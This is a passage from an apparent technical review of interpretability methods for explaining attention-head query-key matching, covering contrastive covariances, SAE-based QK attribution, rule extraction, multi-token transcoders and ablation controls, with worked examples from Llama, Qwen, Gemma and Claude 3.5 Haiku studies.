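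Removing what the second layer's attention writes at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. The same removal in the third layer reduced it to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model then still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer select the right kind. These removals affect what the heads transport as well as where they attend, so they do not test the matching on its own.

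### The head as a unit

In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most researchers would call it a previous-token head. That label is incomplete because the boundary pair also affects the head's scores, and the same two parts produce attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. No query or key part lies entirely within one head.

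Bushnaq and colleagues regard this last observation, that a part has weights in several heads, as only indirect evidence of a shared computation. Their method counts a part that writes to six heads as one part, just like a part that writes to a single head, so heads that read the same direction can share a part even if they use that direction independently. The ablation is better evidence, because removing one query part changed the attention of several heads at once.

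Those heads attend to the same recent tokens but appear to take different information from them. The researchers compared the directions from which the heads' value matrices read and found about as much overlap as one would expect from random matrices, or slightly less.

Within each head, the softmax still makes every contribution compete with the others. Head 4 can keep attending to a comma or a line break far back in the text, while attention to such marks fades sooner in other heads, possibly because other pairs outscore them. A pair of directions therefore determines what raises a score, but the resulting amount of attention depends on the head. Describing a pair by a single head can also leave out contributions from other heads, and how much it leaves out varies by pair. Copula verbs attend to "it" mainly through head 3, with a small contribution from head 5, while head 1 provides only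 part of the layer's attention to recent tokens.

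## Evidence from contrasting matched and unmatched pairs

When researchers split a head's weights, they get directions whose meaning they then have to find out. They can also start with a feature and look for the directions in which a head compares it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* by comparing query–key pairs in which the feature matches with pairs in which it does not. Their method requires no training, unlike decompositions with probes or sparse autoencoders.

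### The contrastive covariance

For a query $q$ and a key $k$, the outer product $qk^\top$ is a $d_k \times d_k$ matrix that contains the product of each query entry and each key entry. Its diagonal entries sum to the dot product $q \cdot k$. The other entries do not affect the attention score, but when averaged over many query-key pairs, they show which parts of the query and the key vary together.

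Lee and colleagues average this matrix over many matched pairs, then over many unmatched pairs, and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{matched}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{unmatched}]$$

They call $\Delta C$ the contrastive covariance, although they do not first subtract the mean query and key, which a true covariance requires. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives pairs of directions, each with one direction in the head's query space and one in its key space.

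### Why the other features cancel

Suppose every query contains two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each of them a short list of numbers, and every key contains its own values of the same features, $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. Let the matrices $Q_1$, $Q_2$, $K_1$ and $K_2$ describe where the head puts them:

$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2'$$

The average outer product then has four terms:

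$$\mathbb{E}[qk^\top] = Q_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top] K_1^\top + Q_1 \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2'^\top] K_2^\top + Q_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 z_1'^\top] K_1^\top + Q_2 \mathbb{E}[z_2 z_2'^\top] K_2^\top$$

To isolate $z_1$, the researcher gives the matched key the query's value of $z_1$ and the unmatched key a different value. Both keys get the same $z_2'$, so the second and fourth terms are equal in the two averages and cancel. The third term is zero if the two features are independent and each averages to zero. What remains is

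$$\Delta C = Q_1 \left( \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top \mid \text{unmatched}] \right) K_1^\top$$

This contains only the places where the head puts $z_1$. The second feature cancels out, however strong it is. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) uses the same property to steer language models towards highlighted parts of a prompt.

If the features do not average to zero, the third term can leave a remainder equal to a constant part of the query multiplied by the average difference between matched and unmatched keys. This remainder can arise even if no feature of the query varies with the key.

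### Counting dimensions

Lee and colleagues estimate how many dimensions a feature has (its rank) from the singular values of $\Delta C$. They square the values and count how many of the largest squares they need to reach 99% of the sum, which is the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$. If the singular values are 10 and 2, the squares are 100 and 4. The first accounts for 96% of the sum, so the estimated rank is 2. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the first square accounts for just over 99%, so the estimated rank is 1. The rule can therefore miss a direction a tenth as strong as the main one.

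The estimate also depends on how one writes the weights. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $P$ and $W_K$ by $P^{-\top}$ leaves every score unchanged but turns $\Delta C$ into $P\,\Delta C\,P^{-1}$. The exact rank stays the same, but the singular values can change, so the number of them needed to reach 99% can change too.

$\Delta C$ can be nonzero even if the feature doesn't affect the head's attention scores. Suppose a feature $z$ is either 1 or −1, every query is $(z, 0)$ and every key is $(0, z')$. The product $zz'$ is 1 for matched pairs and −1 for unmatched ones, so $\Delta C$ has an off-diagonal entry of 2. The queries and keys both encode the feature, but their dot product is always zero. In general, a pair of singular directions $u_r$ and $w_r$ of $\Delta C$ with singular value $\sigma_r$ adds $\sigma_r\, u_r \cdot w_r$ to the difference between the average matched and unmatched dot products,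 so perpendicular directions add nothing.

### Heads trained on known features

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads they trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 positions holds a vector of length 32 that combines two features, one of ten labels (the payload), and noise. A separate selector vector contains the two features of one position, embedded through different random matrices, but no label. The head has to find the position whose features match the selector's and report its label.

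In one version of the task, the entries of each feature are 1 or −1, and in the other they come from a normal distribution. The researchers trained heads of size 8 on features with 2 to 6 entries each, and heads of size 16 on features with 4 to 12. The heads reached 99% accuracy, except those of size 8 on the normally distributed features, which reached about 85%.

The method recovered the number of entries in both features as long as together they had fewer entries than the head had dimensions. In a head with 16 dimensions and features of three and five entries, the researchers projected the queries and keys onto the directions recovered for the three-entry feature. The projections formed the eight corners of a cube, one for each combination of 1 and −1, and queries fell on the same corners as keys with the same values. This alignment alone does not show that the head compares queries with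 keys, because the projections would line up in the same way in the example where every dot product is zero.

To test whether the head's attention depends on these directions, they then changed the keys. Let $V$ contain the recovered key-side directions for a feature as its columns. For the position $o$ that originally matched and a randomly chosen target position $t$, the researchers swapped the parts of the two keys that lie along these directions:

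$$\tilde{k}_o = k_o + VV^\top(k_t - k_o), \qquad \tilde{k}_t = k_t + VV^\top(k_o - k_t)$$

On 51,200 test samples, swapping the parts for both features moved all the attention from the original position to the target. Swaps in random subspaces with the same number of dimensions moved much less attention.

### What a random subspace controls for

Swapping any part of two keys may change where a head attends, so a comparison with random subspaces is necessary. The strength of this test depends on the subspace's size, because swapping a random subspace with $r$ of the head's $d_k$ dimensions moves each score, on average, $r/d_k$ of the way to the other. With 8 of 16 dimensions, the two scores would be equal on average. Lee and colleagues found that random subspaces did better as the features took up more of the head's dimensions, because the swap then replaces nearly the whole key.

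Llama 3.1-8B, one of the language models they studied next, has heads with 128 dimensions, so five random dimensions would move only about 4% of the score difference. A recovered subspace can easily beat that, but it might do so just because keys vary a lot along its directions, whatever feature those directions represent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that remove subspaces from a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. The random control matched the number of dimensions but not the amount of activity in them. The researchers also used the same random subspace in three training runs, so the runs do not show how much results vary between random subspaces.

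A stricter control uses other directions that the model is known to use. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) removes subspaces for months and weekdays in Mistral-7B and measures the probability of month or weekday names. The controls are random subspaces, a second subspace for the same concept, and the subspace for the other concept. Removing the selected subspace lowered the probabilities sharply, while none of the controls changed them much. A similar control for an attention head could swap the parts of the keys that represent an unrelated feature.

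*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues for judging every intervention on a subspace against the effect of patching the full activation at the same place. In a head without rotary position encoding, swapping two whole keys exchanges their attention weights. Swapping both features in the artificial task had almost the same effect, so the two subspaces together contained nearly everything the head used to tell the positions apart.

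### When the features do not fit

If two features have more entries than the head has dimensions, the head cannot keep them apart, and the method no longer recovers their ranks. To examine this, Lee and colleagues computed how strongly each entry of the features at the query interacts with each entry at the key:

$$G = B^\top W_Q^\top W_K A$$

Here the matrix $B$ embeds the features in the selector, and $A$ embeds them in the 16 vectors. When the features fitted, the large values of $G$ lay on its diagonal, so each entry at the query interacted mainly with the same entry at the key. When they did not fit, entries of one feature also interacted with entries of the other, which is superposition inside the query–key space. A recovered direction for $z_1$ may then also respond to $z_2$, in which case swapping along it changes both.

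With the 1 and −1 features, heads of size 8 reached 99% accuracy even when the features overlapped, with 12 entries in total. The head only has to give the correct position a clearly higher score than the other 15, so it can tolerate some interference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this compression possible, because it gives most of the weight to the highest score.

The overlap need not affect all directions equally. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a preliminary experiment with toy heads that had 5 or 10 dimensions and up to twice as many pairs of features to match. Most of the singular directions of the weights still corresponded to a single feature, and the overlap was mainly in the weakest direction.

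Researchers don't yet know how often features overlap inside the heads of real language models. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes constructions that reduce interference by dividing the comparisons among several heads, so a model might avoid overloading any one of them. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, the company's researchers reported significant evidence of attention superposition in language models. But that finding concerns attention behaviours in general, not features that overlap within one head's queries and keys.

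### Categories in lists

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They began with filter heads, which attend to the list items that belong to a requested category (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025).

They wrote 2,000 prompts, each listing items from several categories and then requesting one category. They selected the three heads that most favoured the requested items. The queries came from the last token. For each requested category, the matched keys came from its items and the unmatched keys from the other items.

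Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a $\Delta C$ of rank one. The researchers combined the five directions into one subspace and projected queries and keys onto it. Queries and keys for the same category were aligned, apart from an overall difference between queries and keys. With 13 categories, related ones such as animals and birds formed neighbouring clusters.

The rank of one is less informative than it looks. All the queries behind the matrix for fruits come from requests for fruit. If their remaining variation is unrelated to the keys, then

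$$\Delta C \approx \bar{q}\,(\bar{k}_{\text{fruit}} - \bar{k}_{\text{other}})^\top$$

where the bars denote averages. This matrix has rank one however many directions the head uses to represent fruits. For the same reason, a single category's matrix cannot distinguish a head that matches fruit with a request for fruit from one that prefers fruit whatever the request. Evidence for matching has to come from comparing categories. The queries did change with the request and lined up with the keys of the same category, which is what matching would produce, but as in the artificial task, alignment alone does not prove it.

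The intervention gives more direct evidence that the heads use these directions. In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the five-dimensional parts of two items' keys, one item from the requested category and one from another. This moved much more attention than swapping five random dimensions, but it did not move all of the attention. They conclude that these heads also use features that their method did not capture.

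### Order and identity

The second application is how a model tracks which things belong together. A prompt lists nine objects in nine boxes, using sentences such as "The jam is in Box Z", and ends with the question "Which box is the jam in?" A head could find the box by its order in the list (attending to the second box because the jam was in the second pair) or by the identity of the object (attending to the box associated with jam). Lee and colleagues call the first kind of feature an order ID and the second a lexical feature.

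They built a separate contrast for each, using 3,000 prompts. They took queries from the last token and keys from the box labels, and studied the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

| | Order contrast | Lexical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Matched key | The box whose order matches that of the requested object | The box of the requested object |
| Unmatched key | The other boxes in the prompt | The same box in a copy of the prompt with a different object in it |
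| Kept the same | The set of objects and the requested object | The box and its place in the list |
| Usual rank | 2 or 3 | 9 or 10 |

The order contrast does not completely remove identity. Because the requested object is always the same, the matched box also differs from the others in being associated with that object. If order and identity add together in the queries and keys, this association contributes at most one extra dimension, though that is a substantial share of 2 or 3 dimensions. The researchers reduced this risk by testing the order directions on requests for objects they had not used to build the contrast.

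Queries and keys for the same order were aligned within the recovered subspace, as they were for categories. Principal component analysis of the unprojected queries and keys also showed order in the first few components, but it could not determine the rank of the order feature or locate the lexical feature. The estimated ranks levelled off as the researchers used more objects, so a head does not appear to need a new dimension for every object.

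In 1,000 test prompts, swapping either the order part or the lexical part between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect.

Some of the rest may come from a third mechanism, which Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) call the reflexive mechanism in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In this mechanism, the last token already contains a pointer to the answer itself, which the model uses to retrieve "Z" directly. The lexical contrast could not detect this because the box label is the same in the matched and unmatched keys. The paper found signs of all three mechanisms in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

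Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that order becomes unreliable in long lists. In lists of 20 groups with three items each, order accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's behaviour in the middle of the list, and many other answers came from nearby positions. Representing nine positions in two or three dimensions would be consistent with this confusion between neighbours, though neither study tests the connection.

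Both Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, and Lee and colleagues do not specify whether they take queries and keys before or after the rotation. This matters especially for the order contrast, because the rotation makes vectors with the same content differ by position.

### The leftover part of the score

The recovered directions also let one divide a single attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order directions, then project what remains onto the lexical directions:

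$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Each part contributes to the score its dot product with a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The researchers remove the order part first because its subspace is smaller, so any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards order.

In the example shown, identity contributed more than order, perhaps because its subspace has more dimensions. The order part also gave some score to Box B, and the lexical part gave some to Box A, but both boxes were incorrect. Such errors can be invisible in the attention weights if the other parts of the score outweigh them.

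The two features explained only part of the scores. Measuring how much of the attention they leave unexplained would require comparing the leftover contributions between boxes, because the softmax cancels anything $q_{\text{rest}}$ adds equally to every box.

### Who chooses the feature

Lee and colleagues consider it a limitation that their method requires choosing a feature in advance. The matched and unmatched pairs define that feature, but the model may divide its information differently. In the artificial task, they defined $z_1$ as a single feature with several entries, but the diagonal of $G$ showed that the heads compared the entries separately. The researchers call this a feature split.

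The diagonal alone is weak evidence that the separate entries are the units the head uses. If its values are all equal, the score depends on $z_1 \cdot z_1'$, which has the same form after any rotation of the entries. Only unequal values would favour particular axes. In either case, the method returns the whole subspace but not how to divide it.

A category can also be narrower than what the head responds to. The copula detector that Bushnaq and colleagues found responds to "it" whether or not the word refers to something. If a researcher had contrasted "she" with only the "it" that refers to nothing, as in "It is unusual", the contrast would probably have produced a clear direction, and swapping along that direction would have moved attention. But it would still have been wrong to label the feature as "it" that refers to nothing.

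Lee and colleagues suggest looking for a way to decompose the query–key space without choosing features, but they expect two difficulties. Features may have different numbers of dimensions, and several components may make a head attend to the same token, which would make those components hard to tell apart.

### Building a contrast for part of speech

The following design is an illustration, not an experiment from the literature. Suppose we want to know whether a head matches verbs at the query with nouns at the key. We could compare nouns with other words, but nouns also differ from other words in meaning, frequency and typical position. Words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, allow a closer comparison:

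- The day we had a walk ended well.
- The day we had to walk ended well.
- The day we had a walk before dinner ended well.
- The day we had to walk before dinner ended well.

The key comes from "walk", the sixth word in every sentence. The query comes from the next word, so the distance is always one. That word is a verb ("ended") in the first two sentences and a preposition ("before") in the last two. "Walk" is never the subject of "ended", so the design separates nouns from subjects.

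Comparing only the first two sentences would not be enough, because a head that favours nouns for every query would also pass. We therefore need the contrast between noun and verb keys for both kinds of query. With $C_{\text{verb, noun}}$ for the average outer product of verb queries and noun keys, and similar names for the other combinations, the final matrix is

$$(C_{\text{verb, noun}} - C_{\text{verb, verb}}) - (C_{\text{prep, noun}} - C_{\text{prep, verb}})$$

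The table shows how this removes a constant preference. It compares the average scores of a head that matches verbs with nouns, like the invented head from the worked example, with those of a head that gives nouns 3 points whatever the query is.

| Head | Verb to noun | Verb to verb | Preposition to noun | Preposition to verb | Final contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches verbs with nouns | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
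| Always favours nouns | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The query at "ended" may contain information about whether "walk" was a noun, so we can hold the query fixed by pairing the query vector from one version with the keys from both, and then repeat this with the query from the other version. In a left-to-right model, the words after "walk" cannot affect its key.

In these four sentences, the noun still follows "a" and the verb still follows "to", so the head might respond to the previous word instead of the part of speech. The full set of prompts should therefore vary these cues, for example with "the walk" and "would walk", and include other words such as "drink", "rest" and "swim".

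We would learn little from the rank of the resulting matrix, because averaging over two kinds of query and two kinds of key makes its rank close to one by construction. A better test is to swap the recovered part of the key between the noun and verb versions of new words and measure the attention from both kinds of query. If the head matches verbs with nouns, the swap should change the attention scores from "ended" more than those from "before". A second check is whether ordinary nouns with no verb form, such as "kitchen", also score highly along the recovered direction, because a head might treat words like "walk" as a special case.

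## Evidence from splitting attention scores into learned features

Contrasting matched and unmatched pairs tests a feature the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their own directions, so they can also reveal features that nobody thought to test. Kamath and colleagues use these directions to split the attention score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. They call this QK attribution.

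### Multiplying out the score

An SAE describes a stream vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus a bias $m$ that is the same for every token. The part that the SAE fails to reconstruct is the error $e$:

$$x_i = \sum_a \alpha_a f_a + m + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c \beta_c f_c + m + e_j$$

Putting both into the score formula gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Big( \sum_a \sum_c \alpha_a \beta_c\, f_a^\top W_{QK} f_c + \sum_c \beta_c\, m^\top W_{QK} f_c + \sum_a \alpha_a\, f_a^\top W_{QK}\, m + m^\top W_{QK}\, m + E_{ij} \Big)$$

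where $E_{ij}$ collects every term that contains an error. The terms add up to the exact score, and the researcher lists them by size. In a model without normalisation or rotary position encoding, the two terms with $m$ on the key side cancel in the softmax, like those from a key bias.

The invented head from the worked example gave "keys" a score of 5 when the query came from "were". Suppose an SAE finds the verb, noun and plural directions but reconstructs the two words imperfectly. At "were", the verb feature has strength 0.8 and the plural feature 0.9. The bias supplies the other 0.2 along the verb direction, and the error contains the missing 0.1 along the number direction. At "keys", the noun feature has strength 0.9 and the plural feature 1, and the error contains the missing 0.1 along the noun direction. The score then splits as follows:

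| Query side | Noun feature | Plural feature | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb feature | 2.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Plural feature | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The largest term pairs the verb with the noun, and the second largest pairs the two plurals. Every query shares a preference for nouns, which accounts for the 0.54. Terms with an error contribute half a point, or 10% of the score.

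### Choosing which heads to explain

A large model has far too many heads and token pairs to inspect them all. Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features in one prompt influence each other and the output. For each link between a feature at position $j$ and a feature one layer later at position $i$, they calculate how much each head contributes:

$$\alpha_s\, \alpha_t\, \big(f_t^\top W_O W_V f_s\big)\, A_{ij}$$

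Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the directions of the earlier and later features, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ are their activities. A head scores highly only if it attends to position $j$ and carries relevant information from that position. The researchers apply QK attribution to the heads with the highest scores.

The two features must be in adjacent layers because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that influences through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so the graph may hold only for the prompt it was built from.

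### Copying a name

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" look both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads stopped the copying. When Kamath and colleagues also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads was enough to stop it. This fits their suspicion that later heads otherwise compensate for the removal, an effect called self-repair.

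The evidence for two independent matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt comes only from the attributions. Kamath and colleagues report no intervention that removes one match while leaving the other in place. They also leave out position. If a text mentioned several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but the feature pairs they describe would not explain how it does so.

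### Finding an opposite

Haiku completes a French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). An earlier attribution graph had linked features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They could not explain what activates such heads on this prompt.

QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features at the query. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited these, "grand" became much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" and French synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features at the key had a similar but weaker effect.

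If a head gave certain keys higher scores regardless of the query, changing the keys could have an effect, but changing the query would not. The result for the "opposite" features is therefore better evidence of matching than the result for "Aunt Sally", where the researchers changed only the keys.

### Choosing an answer

In another prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B. The earlier graph showed only that the model had copied "B" from the list. QK attribution traced the choice to the heads attending more strongly to keys with "correct answer" features.

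To test this, the researchers inhibited the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B, and in further runs also added them to the keys for option A or C. These changes altered Haiku's choice of answer, which shows that the heads read these features and that the output depends on them.

They could not fully explain why the feature is active on 1945. The activation appears to come from features for 1945 as the end of World War II, combined with features for the end of the war in the question. SAE errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

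### Checking a statement

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, but "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that attend from the color in the question to "banana". "Concordance heads" do so when the color fits the banana, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

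The attributions for the two sets had opposite signs. Pairing yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and pairing red with banana did the reverse.

In the yellow prompt, the researchers then inhibited a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is the clearest evidence of matching among these cases, because only the query changed and attention to the same word moved in opposite directions in the two sets of heads. In other experiments, scaling the output of a single head from either set was enough to change the answer.

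Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest this may be because each concordance head checks a different aspect of a statement and several have to agree, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads did so when it was wrong. A query feature for numbers spaced 5 apart interacted with the features for "5" and "6". So the model seems to check whether the numbers fit a familiar sequence, without first calculating the sum.

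We can check part of this account without an SAE by looking at the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$. If a unit vector $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $u^\top W_{QK}\, u = \lambda$. When $u$ is present at both query and key, it therefore raises the score if $\lambda$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda$ is negative. Kamath and colleagues found mostly positive eigenvalues for the concordance heads and mostly negative ones for the discordance heads.

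### From feature pairs to written rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe what heads do on any text, not only on one prompt. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and used an existing SAE for the residual stream. For each output feature, they looked for pairs of input features that make the head attend to a token and take from it something that activates the output feature. They then wrote the pairs as rules of three types:

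| Rule | When the output feature is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | One token occurs earlier and another is the current token | "If" earlier, "then" now |
| Absence | The skip-gram occurs and a certain distractor does not | "://" earlier, "com" now, no "twitter" in the text |
| Counting | A token occurs often enough, or more often than another | More active the more often "games" occurs |

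With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept the 100 key features that most strongly promoted the output feature and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small set of texts. Ranking by sensitivity identified more of the active cases with fewer rules, but with more false alarms.

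About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the output features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers. The test measured how well the rules predicted whether the output feature was active, not how well they predicted attention weights. It was also lenient, because the positive examples were the texts on which the feature was most active and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts would rarely include near misses, where the rule applies but the feature is inactive. The test also gave a precision of 1 to rules that never predicted an active feature.

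Absence rules arise from competition in the softmax. In the table's example, "com" has an attention score of 0.079 with "://" and 0.097 with "twitter", measured between feature directions. "Twitter" therefore draws attention away from "://", but what the head reads from "twitter" does not activate the output feature. Over a quarter of the output features in the first layer had such a distractor, and a majority did across all layers. The researchers also added one to four copies of a distractor to the beginning of texts, and the output feature became less active with each copy. Reading only the texts on which a feature is most active would hardly reveal such a rule, because the distractor is usually missing from them.

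The method assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the feature whose content the head passes on. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample, an output feature that is active when the previous word is an adjective. The head would attend to that word because of its position, but pass on the information that it is an adjective.

### Feature pairs without any text

The factor $f_a^\top W_{QK} f_c$ does not depend on the prompt, so one can calculate it for every pair of features in an SAE. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each feature as a token and used the softmax to calculate how that feature would divide its attention among all the features.

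They called a feature a query specialist if it gave more than 95% of its attention to ten key features in at least one head. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. A key hub was a feature that received, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attended to it most. Key hubs made up 6% of features in Gemma-2-9B and fewer than 1% in Llama.

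Liu and Deng then removed such features from the residual stream, one at a time, and measured attention in the next layer. For comparison, they removed a feature that was active at the same position, had a direction vector of nearly the same length and failed both criteria in every head. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing the comparison feature in 93–100% of comparisons, and removing a key hub changed the attention from later tokens more in 88–98%. The absolute effect of removing a key hub was small, with a median change of at most 0.003 in average attention, partly because the average covers many later tokens.

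The comparison is not quite even, because each test used the text on which the tested feature was most active, and the control feature may have been less active there. The results still support the claim that the heads read these features. They do not show that a feature interacts with the particular partners predicted from the weights, because the researchers never changed those partners.

### A score explained, but not the choice

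QK attribution splits the score of one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of other positions. In the invented example, the largest term for "keys" pairs the verb with the noun. But "cabinet" is also a noun, so this term does not affect the choice between the two.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from a rival position. The sign of a contribution is not enough to identify them. Liu and Deng found that the average scores between features in Llama were negative in almost every layer, but only the differences between scores affect attention.

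In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) account for competition between positions without using an SAE. They split the scores into contributions from earlier heads and feed-forward layers, and measure how much each contribution varies across positions. A component that raises all scores equally gets a value of zero. We can apply the same measure to the two terms of the invented head. Over the five words before "were", the noun term has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the number term has one of 1.3. The noun term still ranks first because it separates the two nouns from the other three words. To explain why a head attended more to one position than to another, we have to subtract the second position's terms from the first's.

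### Dependence on the dictionary

The features in a QK attribution come from the dictionary of directions that the SAE learned, and a different SAE would give a different list. If the dictionary lacks a feature that the head reads, its contribution ends up in the error terms. These have no description, much like the part of the score that Lee and colleagues could not assign to order or identity. Liu and Deng leave the error out of their analysis.

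A larger dictionary may also divide one feature into several, and Liu and Deng show that this spreads the original score over more pairs. If an SAE represents a query direction $f$ as the sum of $\alpha f$ and $(1-\alpha) f$, the two parts have fractions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of the original score with any key feature. If it splits both a query feature and a key feature into equal halves, a pair that contributed 4 points becomes four pairs that contribute 1 point each. The total is unchanged, but each new pair ranks lower and may fall below a threshold. Liu and Deng suspect this is one reason fewer features passed their criteria in Llama, whose SAE had 32,768 features, than in Gemma, whose SAE had 16,384.

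### From one prompt to the next

Kamath and colleagues name heads by their role in the prompt they are studying and do not expect heads to have only those roles. An attribution for another prompt may involve different features. Even consistent attributions can suggest a rule that is too broad, as Luger and colleagues found when they tested the line-length head on one year after another. A description based on a few prompts is therefore a hypothesis to test on new prompts, including ones where it predicts the head will not attend.

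### Training features on attention itself

An SAE on the residual stream learns to reconstruct the stream, whether or not any head uses the features it finds. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the multi-token transcoder, a network trained to predict an attention layer's output. It detects features at each token, moves them to other tokens and uses them to make the prediction. Each feature moves according to its own learned mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads.

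The researchers trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that models spread attention features over several heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect this but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

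Multi-token transcoders cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because they take the attention patterns from the original model. To explain this, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they call QK diagonalization. It learns one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys, and pairs them one to one, so that each query feature can interact only with its paired key feature. The method adds the scores from these pairs and applies the softmax, and training compares the result with the head's real attention pattern. Unlike QK attribution, it therefore accounts for competition between positions.

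The results, which the researchers call preliminary, were mixed. With one direction per feature on each side, they could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately using few active features. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, regardless of the total number. These were induction features, and many matched broader categories than identical tokens, such as surnames or syllables beginning with C or K. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of single-direction pairs may not be enough to model attention patterns, and they have turned to features with several directions on each side.

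## Evidence from ablation

Splitting an attention score into feature pairs shows how much each pair contributes to the score, but not what the model would do without that pair, which ablation can test. Ablations of an attention head range from removing its whole output to removing a single direction from its keys.

### What to remove

| Removed | Kept | Claim that the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
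| The head's output | The rest of the model | The model uses the head |
| One attention edge | The head's attention to all other positions | The model uses what the head carries between these two positions |
| The learned attention pattern | The values and the output matrix | The model uses the head's choice of positions |
| One feature in the query or key input | The values and all other features | The head reads the feature, if its scores change; the model uses the reading, if the output changes too |

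None of these ablations tests whether a feature is present, which takes a probe.

Deleting a whole head cannot show which features its queries and keys match. Suppose two heads have the same value and output matrices and attend from "were" to "keys" with the same weight. One attends to "keys" because it is a plural noun, and the other always attends four places back. Deleting either head has exactly the same effect on this sentence, because deletion removes the information the head moves as well as the attention pattern that determines where that information comes from.

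An attention edge is the connection through which one position receives information from another. One can cut it by setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes the attention to other positions, or by setting the weight to zero afterwards, which leaves the other weights unchanged. In "The keys to the cabinet were", the invented head gives "keys" 0.963 of its attention. Removing the score for "keys" raises the weight on "cabinet" from 0.018 to 0.48, so the head starts carrying information from the wrong noun. Setting the weight to zero instead leaves the head with a total weight of 0.037. With either method, a worse prediction is evidence that the model's output depended on information from "keys", but it does not identify the feature that attracted the attention.

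To test routing separately from transport, one can keep the values and replace the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses equal weights for all available positions. With positions counted from zero,

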